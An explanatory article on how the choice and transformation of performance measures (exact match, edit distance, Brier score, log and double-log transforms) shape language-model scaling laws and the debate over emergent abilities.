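# How the choice and transformation of performance measures determine whether language-model scaling laws appear

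## Scaling laws, task scores and the search for a straight line

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining, the long first phase of building a model, adjusts the network's parameters (its numerical weights) so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the scale of pretraining to the quality of the resulting model. They work well when quality is measured by pretraining loss, but erratically for the measures most people care about, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. Whether they seem to work at all depends a good deal on how researchers compute the score and which axes they use to plot it.

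### Loss, compute and the power law

The pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The pretraining loss is the average over all positions, measured in nats. The loss at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, 2.30 nats if it gave 0.1, and zero if it gave 1.

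Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb for estimating it. Running the network forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice that. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, C is therefore roughly 6ND. The largest model in Delphi, an openly released suite from 2026, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. The rule gives 9 × 10²² operations, close to the stated budget of 10²³.

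Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of model size, of data and of compute, with some trends running over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and the exponent for compute is about 0.05. Their formulas head towards zero loss, which they knew could not last, since text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and added a floor:

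L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still suffer, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the penalty for a finite network and the third the penalty for finite training. If a developer divides every compute budget between N and D so as to minimise this loss, both penalties shrink at the same rate in C, with exponent αβ/(α+β). The formula then collapses, with new constants A and α, to

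L = E + A/C^α

Subtract E from both sides and take logarithms:

log(L − E) = log A − α log C

A power law is a straight line with slope −α on a plot of log(L − E) against log C. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that the converse also holds, so a constant slope on these axes implies a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss, L − E, by 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, a tenfold increase leaves 89% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about a million times as much compute.

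Researchers estimate E, the loss floor, along with A and α rather than measuring it, and the line is straight only if the estimate is right. The plotted points level off at high compute if the estimate is too low and fall steeply if it is too high. The best models' losses are now close enough to the estimated floor for such errors to matter. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor for a sample of recent text at 0.317 nats per byte, while the lowest loss it measured, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, was 0.334. Lowering the floor estimate by 0.01 would increase that model's excess loss by about 60%. Even the field's most regular scaling law is therefore a straight line only after subtracting a fitted number and taking a logarithm.

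The straight line also covers only a middle range of scale. Zhao and Ren describe a plateau at very small scale, where a model can do little better than a best guess, followed by the power-law range and then the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model, since different training regimes can have different slopes. In one partial explanation of the law that Zhao and Ren work through, text contains a long tail of features, each rarer and less useful for prediction than the last. The derivation assumes that samples are independent and that a model learns a feature the first time it sees it. The remaining loss, summed over the features not yet seen, then falls as a power of the amount of data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for the power law unclear.

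### Why a straight line is worth having

A straight line has only two constants, so a handful of small training runs can estimate them and leave some runs over to check the fit. The line can then be extended to a model that nobody has trained yet without judging where it will bend. An S-shaped curve is much harder to extrapolate, because scores from small models on its flat left-hand part give almost no information about where the rise begins or stops.

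*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that when the floor is known, fitting the law is ordinary linear regression on log-log axes. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured points. An error in the middle of the fitted range shifts the line slightly up or down, but an error at either end tilts it, which affects the forecast more the further it is from the data. That distance is measured in log compute, which is why a forecast for a thousand times more compute than the data covers can still be usable.

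The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the practice of predicting a large model's loss from smaller runs famous. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the fit to predict the final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI wanted such predictions because extensive tuning was not feasible for a run that size. The Delphi team repeated the exercise openly and registered its forecast in advance. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute of the 10²³-FLOP run it predicted and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

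Task scores for the same Delphi model were much harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve to the accuracy of the smaller Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the fit used models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the curve missed the large model's score of 25.9% by 13 percentage points. Including models up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. Small models score near zero on these problems, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

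GSM8K is a downstream task, meaning that it tests a particular ability rather than text prediction in general. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts the score on such a task from compute, model size, data or loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes the best case as one where the task score is roughly linear in some increasing or decreasing function of the loss. Much of the research on downstream laws is a search for a score and a function that produce this roughly linear relationship.

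### Three scores for one question

Suppose a model is asked "What is 27 + 48?" and each digit is one token. To answer correctly, it must write "7" and then "5". Here are three imaginary models of increasing size, each of which always writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Probability of "7" | Probability of "5" after "7" | Probability of "75" | Answer log-probability | Exact match |
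|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −2.12 | 0 |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1 |

*Exact match* scores an output 1 if it is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. The medium model, for example, assigns a probability of 0.45 to "6" as the first digit, so it writes "65" and scores 0.

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right. On open questions, it is often the average of the exact-match scores. On multiple-choice questions, a model usually counts as right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Random guessing therefore scores about 25% with four options but close to zero on open questions.

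*Answer log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability of the whole correct answer, which equals the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Its negative is the answer's loss, which is 0.58 nats for the large model. This is the same kind of quantity as the pretraining loss, but computed only on the answer's two tokens.

If the models sampled their tokens from these probabilities, the large one would write "75" in 56% of attempts. This is its pass rate on the question, and many coding and mathematics benchmarks report the average pass rate across their questions.

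### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at about 10²³ FLOPs. These thresholds are not fixed properties of the tasks. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA stayed near chance even at their largest sizes, Google's later PaLM beat chance with fewer parameters and less compute.

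*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) splits the definition of emergent abilities into two properties. One is sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. The other is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale this would happen. Either property can occur without the other, since a score can jump at a scale that someone forecast correctly or rise gradually in a way no one foresaw.

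When developers can't predict how task scores will change with scale, they can misjudge a model's design. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design, but PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

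*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence as the most widely used. Some complexity scientists instead require evidence that the network has reorganised internally, which a benchmark curve cannot provide. The dispute over scores has nevertheless relied almost entirely on benchmark curves.

Wei and colleagues had some evidence that apparent jumps in performance depend partly on the score used. On six tasks with such jumps, they also computed the loss on the correct answers, and it improved among small models whose accuracy or exact match stayed flat. They concluded that such scores can mask progress, but also that they could not predict from the loss where the jump would occur. Schaeffer and colleagues went further and argued that the choice of metric produces most reported jumps.

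### Re-scoring and redrawing

Researchers who want a smoother curve can do two quite different things, and the literature often describes both as "transforming" performance.

Changing the metric means rescoring the model's outputs, or the probabilities behind them, by another rule. In the table above, the small and medium models tie at 0 on exact match, but answer log-probability separates them clearly because it keeps information that exact match discards. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the metric when they kept GPT-3's arithmetic outputs fixed and counted the token edits needed to reach the right answer. Researchers also change it when they replace accuracy with the average probability of the correct choice. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) compares these two measures on the same benchmarks.

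A transformation applies a fixed increasing or decreasing function, such as a logarithm, to an existing score without going back to the model's outputs. It either preserves the order of the models or reverses it entirely, and models that tied still tie, so no function of exact match can separate the small model from the medium one. A transformation does change the spacing between scores, and therefore the shape of the curve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), for example, takes the negative log of a benchmark's overall pass rate, a reversible step that turns 50% into 0.69 and 25% into 1.39, and fits a power law with a floor to the result.

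A new score is a transformation of an old one if it can be computed from the old score alone. Otherwise, it is a change of metric. For HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, OpenAI took the log of the pass rate on each problem and then averaged the logs. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average pass rate as two at 50%, but the average negative log is 1.20 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI's measure therefore counts as a change of metric, because computing it requires the separate pass rates.

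Changing the metric and transforming it both have drawbacks. A new metric may recover information that a user doesn't need. Someone who needed the sum of 27 and 48 got a wrong answer from the medium model, however much probability it assigned to "75". With a transformation, the data do not determine which one the analyst should use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that the choice of how to turn loss into a measure of performance "has inherent freedom", and that choice can change the conclusion a reader draws from a graph. If loss follows a pure power law with no floor, its curve flattens when plotted against log compute, and progress seems to be running out. For the same models, the negative logarithm of the loss rises by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in compute, without limit.

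### Fitting the models one has, predicting the one to come

"A scaling law appears" can mean that a curve closely fits the models researchers used to choose its constants, or that the fitted curve accurately predicts the performance of a larger model they left out. Van Adrichem and colleagues call the errors in these two cases fit error and extrapolation error, respectively, and ask for both to be low. Low fit error does not guarantee low extrapolation error, even for pretraining loss, where scaling laws work best.

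Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested this on Hoffmann and colleagues' own data. The formula with N and D described all the runs well when it was fitted to all of them. Its predictions for the runs that used the most compute got worse when those runs were withheld, leaving a fiftyfold gap in compute. Li and Maddison then trained their own models, of up to 2 billion parameters, and compared the formula with an alternative that simulates training as a noisy descent on a simple surface. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fit the low-compute runs more closely, with an error of 0.8 against the alternative's 2.8 (in units of 10⁻⁵ of their error measure). But it was less accurate on held-out runs with up to a thousand times more compute, where its error was 9.0 against the alternative's 2.5.

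Results on other model families are similar. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that, on seven held-out Delphi runs, a fit of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an average error of 0.149 nats, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. *Skaling* (2026) held out the runs that used the most compute in another large suite and cut the formula's pooled error almost fourfold, to 0.6%, by changing how model size and data enter it. Yet *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that much of the literature focuses on how well a law fits existing data, although the practical use of a law is extrapolation.

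A claim about a scaling law should also state how far beyond the fitted compute it was tested. In Li and Maddison's experiments, the two formulas were about equally good up to 20 times the fitted compute, but no longer at 100 times. Tests of task accuracy tend to extrapolate only a short way. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any in the fit, after excluding from the fit every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. That is a much smaller extrapolation than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which spanned a factor of 10,000 in compute.

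## How exact-match and threshold scoring bend a smooth trend

Schaeffer and colleagues use a short calculation to argue that metrics create jumps. They start with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, convert it into the probability of writing one correct token, and then calculate how often a model would get a whole answer right. The resulting curve stays near zero for a while and then climbs, although nothing in the models changes abruptly. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers can make small compounding improvements look like emergence, and Schaeffer and colleagues put that warning into a formula and tested it.

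### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose that the loss on each token of a correct answer follows a power law in compute. The floor E can be left out, because a perfect model could be certain of the answer to a sum:

L = A/C^α

Schaeffer and colleagues used the number of parameters instead of compute, and they chose a power law only for illustration. Any smoothly falling loss would serve. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of writing one token correctly is

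p = exp(−L)

If the answer has T tokens, all equally hard and independent of one another, the chance of an exact match is

p^T = exp(−T × L)

and the expected number of wrong tokens is T × (1 − p). In the table below, the answer has five tokens and each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss.

| Compute | Loss per token | One token correct | All five correct | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
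| 1 | 1 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 3.16 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 60.7% | 8.2% | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 77.9% | 28.7% | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1/8 | 88.2% | 53.5% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 1/16 | 93.9% | 73.2% | 0.30 |

Exact match gains 7.5 percentage points from the first tenfold increase and then 20 and 25 from the next two. The number of wrong tokens improves most at the very start and a little less each time after that. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would think that progress was speeding up, and someone who saw only the last column would think it was slowing down. (On a plot of log(−log accuracy) against log compute, the exact-match column is a straight line.)

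Under this formula, a longer answer shifts the curve along a logarithmic compute axis but doesn't make it sharper, as people often say it does. Multiplying the loss by five has the same effect as going back to a smaller compute budget, so the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to the right, here by a factor of about 210 in compute. The one-token curve also has a flat start, but at scales too small to interest anyone, and a model that guesses among ten digits already gets 10% of them right. A longer answer moves the flat start into the range of models that people test.

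The table also assumes that loss falls very fast. Each halving of pretraining loss takes about a million times more compute, so at that pace the five rows would span 24 orders of magnitude of compute. The formula can therefore produce a visible jump within a real model family only if loss on the answer's tokens falls much faster than loss on general text.

### Thresholds, small tests and missing models

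Multiple-choice questions usually need only one token, so compounding cannot explain a jump on them. Their scoring has a threshold instead, because the model gets full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case as the probability that a continuous underlying score exceeds some fixed value. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares it to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher in training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

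Suppose the underlying score varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 3, and the average score starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. As the average rises from 0 to 6, the share of questions above the threshold is 0.1%, 2.3%, 15.9%, 50%, 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.9%. If the questions were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, that share would rise from 2.3% to 97.7% in two steps instead of four. Exact match also involves thresholds when a model always writes its most likely token, as in the earlier example of 27 + 48.

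A small test set can flatten the start of the curve further. On a test with 100 questions, no model can score between zero and 1%. The first model in the table, whose true accuracy is about 0.7%, would score zero on such a test about half the time, but would get about 67 questions right out of 10,000.

Gaps in size between models can make the climb look steeper. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Without the third and fourth rows of the table, exact match would jump from 8.2% to 73.2%. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics, Wei accepts that a denser series of models might show a smooth rise. But the scores below the threshold would still be flat, so extending them would still not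 predict the rise.

### Two scores that give partial credit

To undo the effect of exact match, Schaeffer and colleagues used *token edit distance*, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's output into the correct answer. If the answer is "75" and each digit is a token, then "65", "7" and "175" are all at distance 1. They treat the average distance as roughly the expected number of wrong tokens, which is the last column of the table. The distance can be lower than the number of wrong tokens when the digits are right but shifted. If the answer is "1234", the output "2341" has a wrong digit in all four places but is only two edits away.

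For multiple choice, they used the *Brier score*, the squared error of the model's probabilities, where lower is better. For a single yes-or-no outcome, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the true outcome. Suppose a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Its multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while its Brier score moves only from 0.260 to 0.240. The Brier score is also *strictly proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its actual probabilities. With more than two options, the full score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong ones, which makes the score harder to predict.

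A metric that gives partial credit can still produce a sharp curve. BLEU, a common score for translations, compares the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in an output with those in a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four results. A perfect three-word output scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a score based on shared subsequences, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly, such as from 5% to 10%.

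### Re-scoring GPT-3 and LaMDA

The first experiments tested GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks where others had reported emergence, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and then jumped for the larger ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. Roughly as the formula implies, accuracy fell approximately geometrically with each extra digit, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to answer length.

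They then went back to exact match and generated more test questions. All four models now scored above chance on both tasks, including the small ones that had appeared unable to do them at all. This is perhaps their most telling result, because they got it without changing the contested metric.

The experiment covers only four models, though, and does not support the word "predictable". Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the re-scored points rise smoothly, but they did not fit a curve to the three smaller models and use it to forecast the fourth, so the experiment does not measure extrapolation error.

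Outsiders could not access other model families, so Schaeffer and colleagues next analyzed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. To find candidate jumps, they used an existing "emergence score", which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model to the next larger one (the square root of the median squared change). The score is negative if the best result came from a smaller model than the worst. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. Wei's hand-made list of emergent tasks involved only 4 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

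The emergence score is sensitive to a long run of zeros. In the table, the exact-match column scores only 3.6, slightly below the wrong-token column's 4.0 if a fall counts as an improvement. If we add seven smaller models that all score exactly zero on exact match, more than half of the steps are zero and the emergence score becomes infinite. A family like LaMDA, with 13 sizes starting at 2 million parameters, could include many such zeros.

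The 92% figure is less decisive than it looks because Schaeffer and colleagues do not report what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If most do, then most jumps would appear under those metrics whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That gives up to roughly 90,000 combinations, and some of their curves would look sharp by chance.

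The LaMDA test avoids the problem of base rates because it compares two metrics on the same tasks. LaMDA's outputs are available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could pick tasks on which the model family's multiple-choice grade jumped. When they computed the Brier score on those tasks instead, the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. Small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, made steadily smaller errors as their size increased. But when the researchers counted only the images whose squared error fell below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain size. They got similar jumps with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group was right. A classifier that is right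 50% of the time on single characters gets a group of five entirely right 3% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. These experiments show that the mechanism can work in any kind of network, but not that it caused the jumps in the language models that started the debate.

### When one error leads to another

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens in an answer are not independent. This matters less than one might expect for exact match, because the probability of a complete answer is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If L is the average loss on the tokens of one particular answer of T tokens, each predicted after the correct tokens before it, then exp(−T × L) is exactly the probability that the model will write that answer when it samples, whether or not the tokens are independent.

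The formula is only approximate when one average loss is used for questions of unequal difficulty, or when a question has more than one correct answer. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that even the string "123" can come from three different token sequences in GPT-4's vocabulary. Calculating the model's chance of success from the loss on just one of them gives too low an estimate.

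The formula for edit distance is more sensitive to dependence, because it also requires knowing how the model continues after a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task. Models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a set, then saw one word per turn and had to report the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the tasks by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed more than half of the tasks without an error through turn 68.

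Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, since accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors. But when Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy fell further, and more errors in the history led to more errors afterwards. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Where the effect occurs, errors cluster. The first error already reduces exact match to zero, so later errors don't change that score, but each one increases the edit distance.

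Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the dependence on length directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, adding and multiplying. Raising a fixed success rate per token to the power of the length did not fit the results well. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects relevant earlier tokens, build up together until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If that number is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

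1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

Under this formula, a model that solves half of all tasks of length 100 solves 94% of those of length 50 and 16% of those of length 200. If errors were independent, it would solve 71% and 25%. Real accuracy therefore stays high for longer than independent errors would imply, then drops faster. The formula fit almost every case, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a prescribed method, the formula fit that case too. They suspect that the model had been switching methods according to the length of the numbers.

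Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the assumption that all tokens are equally hard. They argue that a small share of "key" tokens, perhaps 5% to 10%, accounts for most of the risk of error, so the T in the exponent should be the number of difficult decisions rather than the length of the text. This is plausible for prose but less so for sums, where any digit can be wrong. Their evidence comes from other studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

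Token errors may not be independent, so one can't safely calculate whole-answer accuracy by raising average token accuracy to a power. Either way, a jump in exact match need not reflect a jump in the model's ability, because a score that requires every part to be right will lag behind a score that counts the correct parts.

### How many of the reported jumps are artefacts

Wei and colleagues had considered the exact-match explanation a year earlier and called it incomplete, because many emergent tasks were classification tasks, which have no long answer over which errors could compound. They also noted that on three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, the jump appeared under every available metric, including several that give partial credit.

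Schaeffer and colleagues answer the point about classification well, since multiple-choice grading imposes its own threshold. Their answer on partial credit covers only some of the metrics. They simulated BLEU and ROUGE, two of the metrics Wei and colleagues used, and found that both change sharply, but they did not simulate BLEURT, which also showed the jumps. Wei also notes that even the loss on the correct answer has a large kink on one task, transcribing the phonetic alphabet.

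Schaeffer and colleagues made a weaker claim for their theory in the published paper than in the preprint. In the preprint of May 2023, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. Schaeffer went as far in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the version published at a conference later that year, they called the metric "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that nothing in the paper implies that language models cannot have such abilities.

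The published wording matches the evidence. The experiments prove that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, and make it very likely that this happened with GPT-3's arithmetic and the re-scored LaMDA tasks. They don't establish this for the many tasks and model families that could not be re-scored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics.

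### When the sharp score is the one people want

Even where the metric produces the jump, it may be the right metric. Wei's example is a user who asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be of little use, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Under token edit distance, for example, 37 and 98 are both one edit away from 38 if each digit is a token, although 37 is off by 1 and 98 by 60.

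Many useful tasks resemble the sum in this respect. A long chain of reasoning can fail because of one bad step, as Windows on Theory points out, and we often do not know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable steps until someone has solved it. Until then, we have no smooth measure of the steps. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of their own. They advise forecasting with continuous metrics where possible, and using much larger test sets where only a sharp metric is suitable.

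Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that if users care about exact match, a smooth rise in another score does not explain why exact match rises suddenly. They therefore reject the change of metric, but they accept the argument about small tests. They kept the original criterion of success and sampled up to 100,000 answers per question, which let them detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine (2024) that the theory does not predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

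The objection is strong against edit distance and the Brier score on their own, because nobody can recover the number of exact matches from an average edit distance. It is weaker against the formula, which calculates the sharp quantity from the smooth one. From the first three rows of the table, an analyst could extrapolate the loss to 1/16 and calculate that 73.2% of answers would be right. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would matter a great deal if it could predict the sharp score this way, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

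A forecast of this kind needs a very accurate estimate of the loss. An error of 0.01 nats per token changes the predicted exact-match rate by about 5% for a five-token answer and by a factor of 2.7 for a 100-token answer.

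## Which transformation straightens which curve

The formula that converts token loss into exact match also works in reverse. If a score curves because the metric multiplies many probabilities together, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and an analyst can then look for a power law in the result. Analysts who assume a different curve shape use a different transformation. Some transformation of the vertical axis will straighten any curve that never stops rising, so a straight line is informative only when the transformation follows from a formula with few constants. Four such formulas recur in work on downstream tasks.

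### Taking the logarithm twice

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple first considered a plain power law for accuracy in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Such a curve bends the same way everywhere when plotted against compute, but on some tests their models' accuracy rose faster and faster at low compute and then slowed down. They therefore applied the power law to the logarithm of accuracy, Q:

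−log Q = A/C^α

Taking logarithms again gives

log(−log Q) = log A − α log C

This is a straight line with slope −α on a plot of log(−log Q) against log C. The five-token example from the previous section fits it exactly, because its −log accuracy is five times the loss per token.

| Compute | Accuracy | −log accuracy | log(−log accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 5 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 8.2% | 2.5 | 0.92 |
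| 100 | 28.7% | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 0.625 | −0.47 |
| 10,000 | 73.2% | 0.3125 | −1.16 |

The third column halves at each step, so the fourth falls by 0.69 every time. Here α is 0.30, since 10^(−0.30) is one half.

The straight line follows for a single question if the loss on its answer is a power law that approaches zero. Krajewski and colleagues do not derive the law for a benchmark's overall accuracy, which averages many different questions, but present it as an empirical finding.

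The slope is easiest to interpret when scores are high, because −log Q is then almost equal to the error rate, and the error rate itself falls as a power of compute. At 95% accuracy, for example, −log Q is 0.051 and the error rate is 0.05. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. This α is larger than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.05 because Hoffmann and colleagues subtract a floor from the loss, and the remainder falls faster than the total.

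The formula rises from 0 with no compute to 1 with unlimited compute. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% cannot be plotted, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The plot also stretches the top of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to 71%, since both halve −log Q. On a test of 200 questions, going from 98% to 99% takes two more right answers.

Krajewski and colleagues also give a version with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, which copies the shape of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula but leaves out the floor:

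−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The two versions are not quite compatible. If a developer always trains on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, so the two terms fall as C^(−α/2) and C^(−β/2). Their sum is a single power law only if α equals β. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the fitted exponents are 0.37 and 0.38, and a single line fits very well. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, they are 0.51 and 0.23. The size of the slope would then fall from about 0.25 towards 0.12 as compute grew, and a straight line could approximate only part of the curve.

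### Error as an exponential of loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead of compute. They noticed that the share of wrong answers, averaged over many tasks, fell faster and faster as loss fell, and they described it with three fitted constants:

Err = ε − k exp(−γL)

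Moving ε to the other side and taking logarithms gives

log(ε − Err) = log k − γL

so the line is straight when log(ε − Err) is on the vertical axis and the loss itself, without a logarithm, is on the horizontal one.

The same equation is a power law in *perplexity*, which is exp(L). A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Since exp(−γL) is the same number as exp(L) raised to the power −γ, the formula becomes

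Err = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ)

This is Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for exact match when ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer. Gadre and colleagues fit all three constants to the data, which allows for tasks where guessing earns some marks and for answers that vary in length.

Here ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and ε − Err is a model's improvement over that error. Cutting the loss by 0.1 nats multiplies the improvement by exp(0.1γ). The lowest possible error is ε − k exp(−γE), which a model reaches when its loss falls to its minimum, E. The formula doesn't require this lowest error to be zero, and even allows it to be negative. The logarithm of ε − Err is undefined for any model whose error is ε or higher.

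The law is closer to the double logarithm than it looks. If the loss is E + λ/C^η, with constants λ and η, then substituting it into the formula gives

accuracy = (1 − ε) + k exp(−γE) × exp(−γλ/C^η)

The last factor has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' law, exp(−A/C^α). Both laws therefore describe the same kind of curve against compute, but Gadre and colleagues fit the curve's two end points, while Krajewski and colleagues fix them in advance.

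Gadre and colleagues tested the law on 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They kept the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models had scored 10 points above chance. They fitted the law to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much compute to train as all six together.

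For the RedPajama collection, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the measured error. This precision must be partly luck, because the same procedure missed by 0.14% on a second collection and 2.94% on the third. It also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the miss on RedPajama grew to 10.6%. The choice of tasks mattered less, since averaging over all 46 still kept the miss below 3%.

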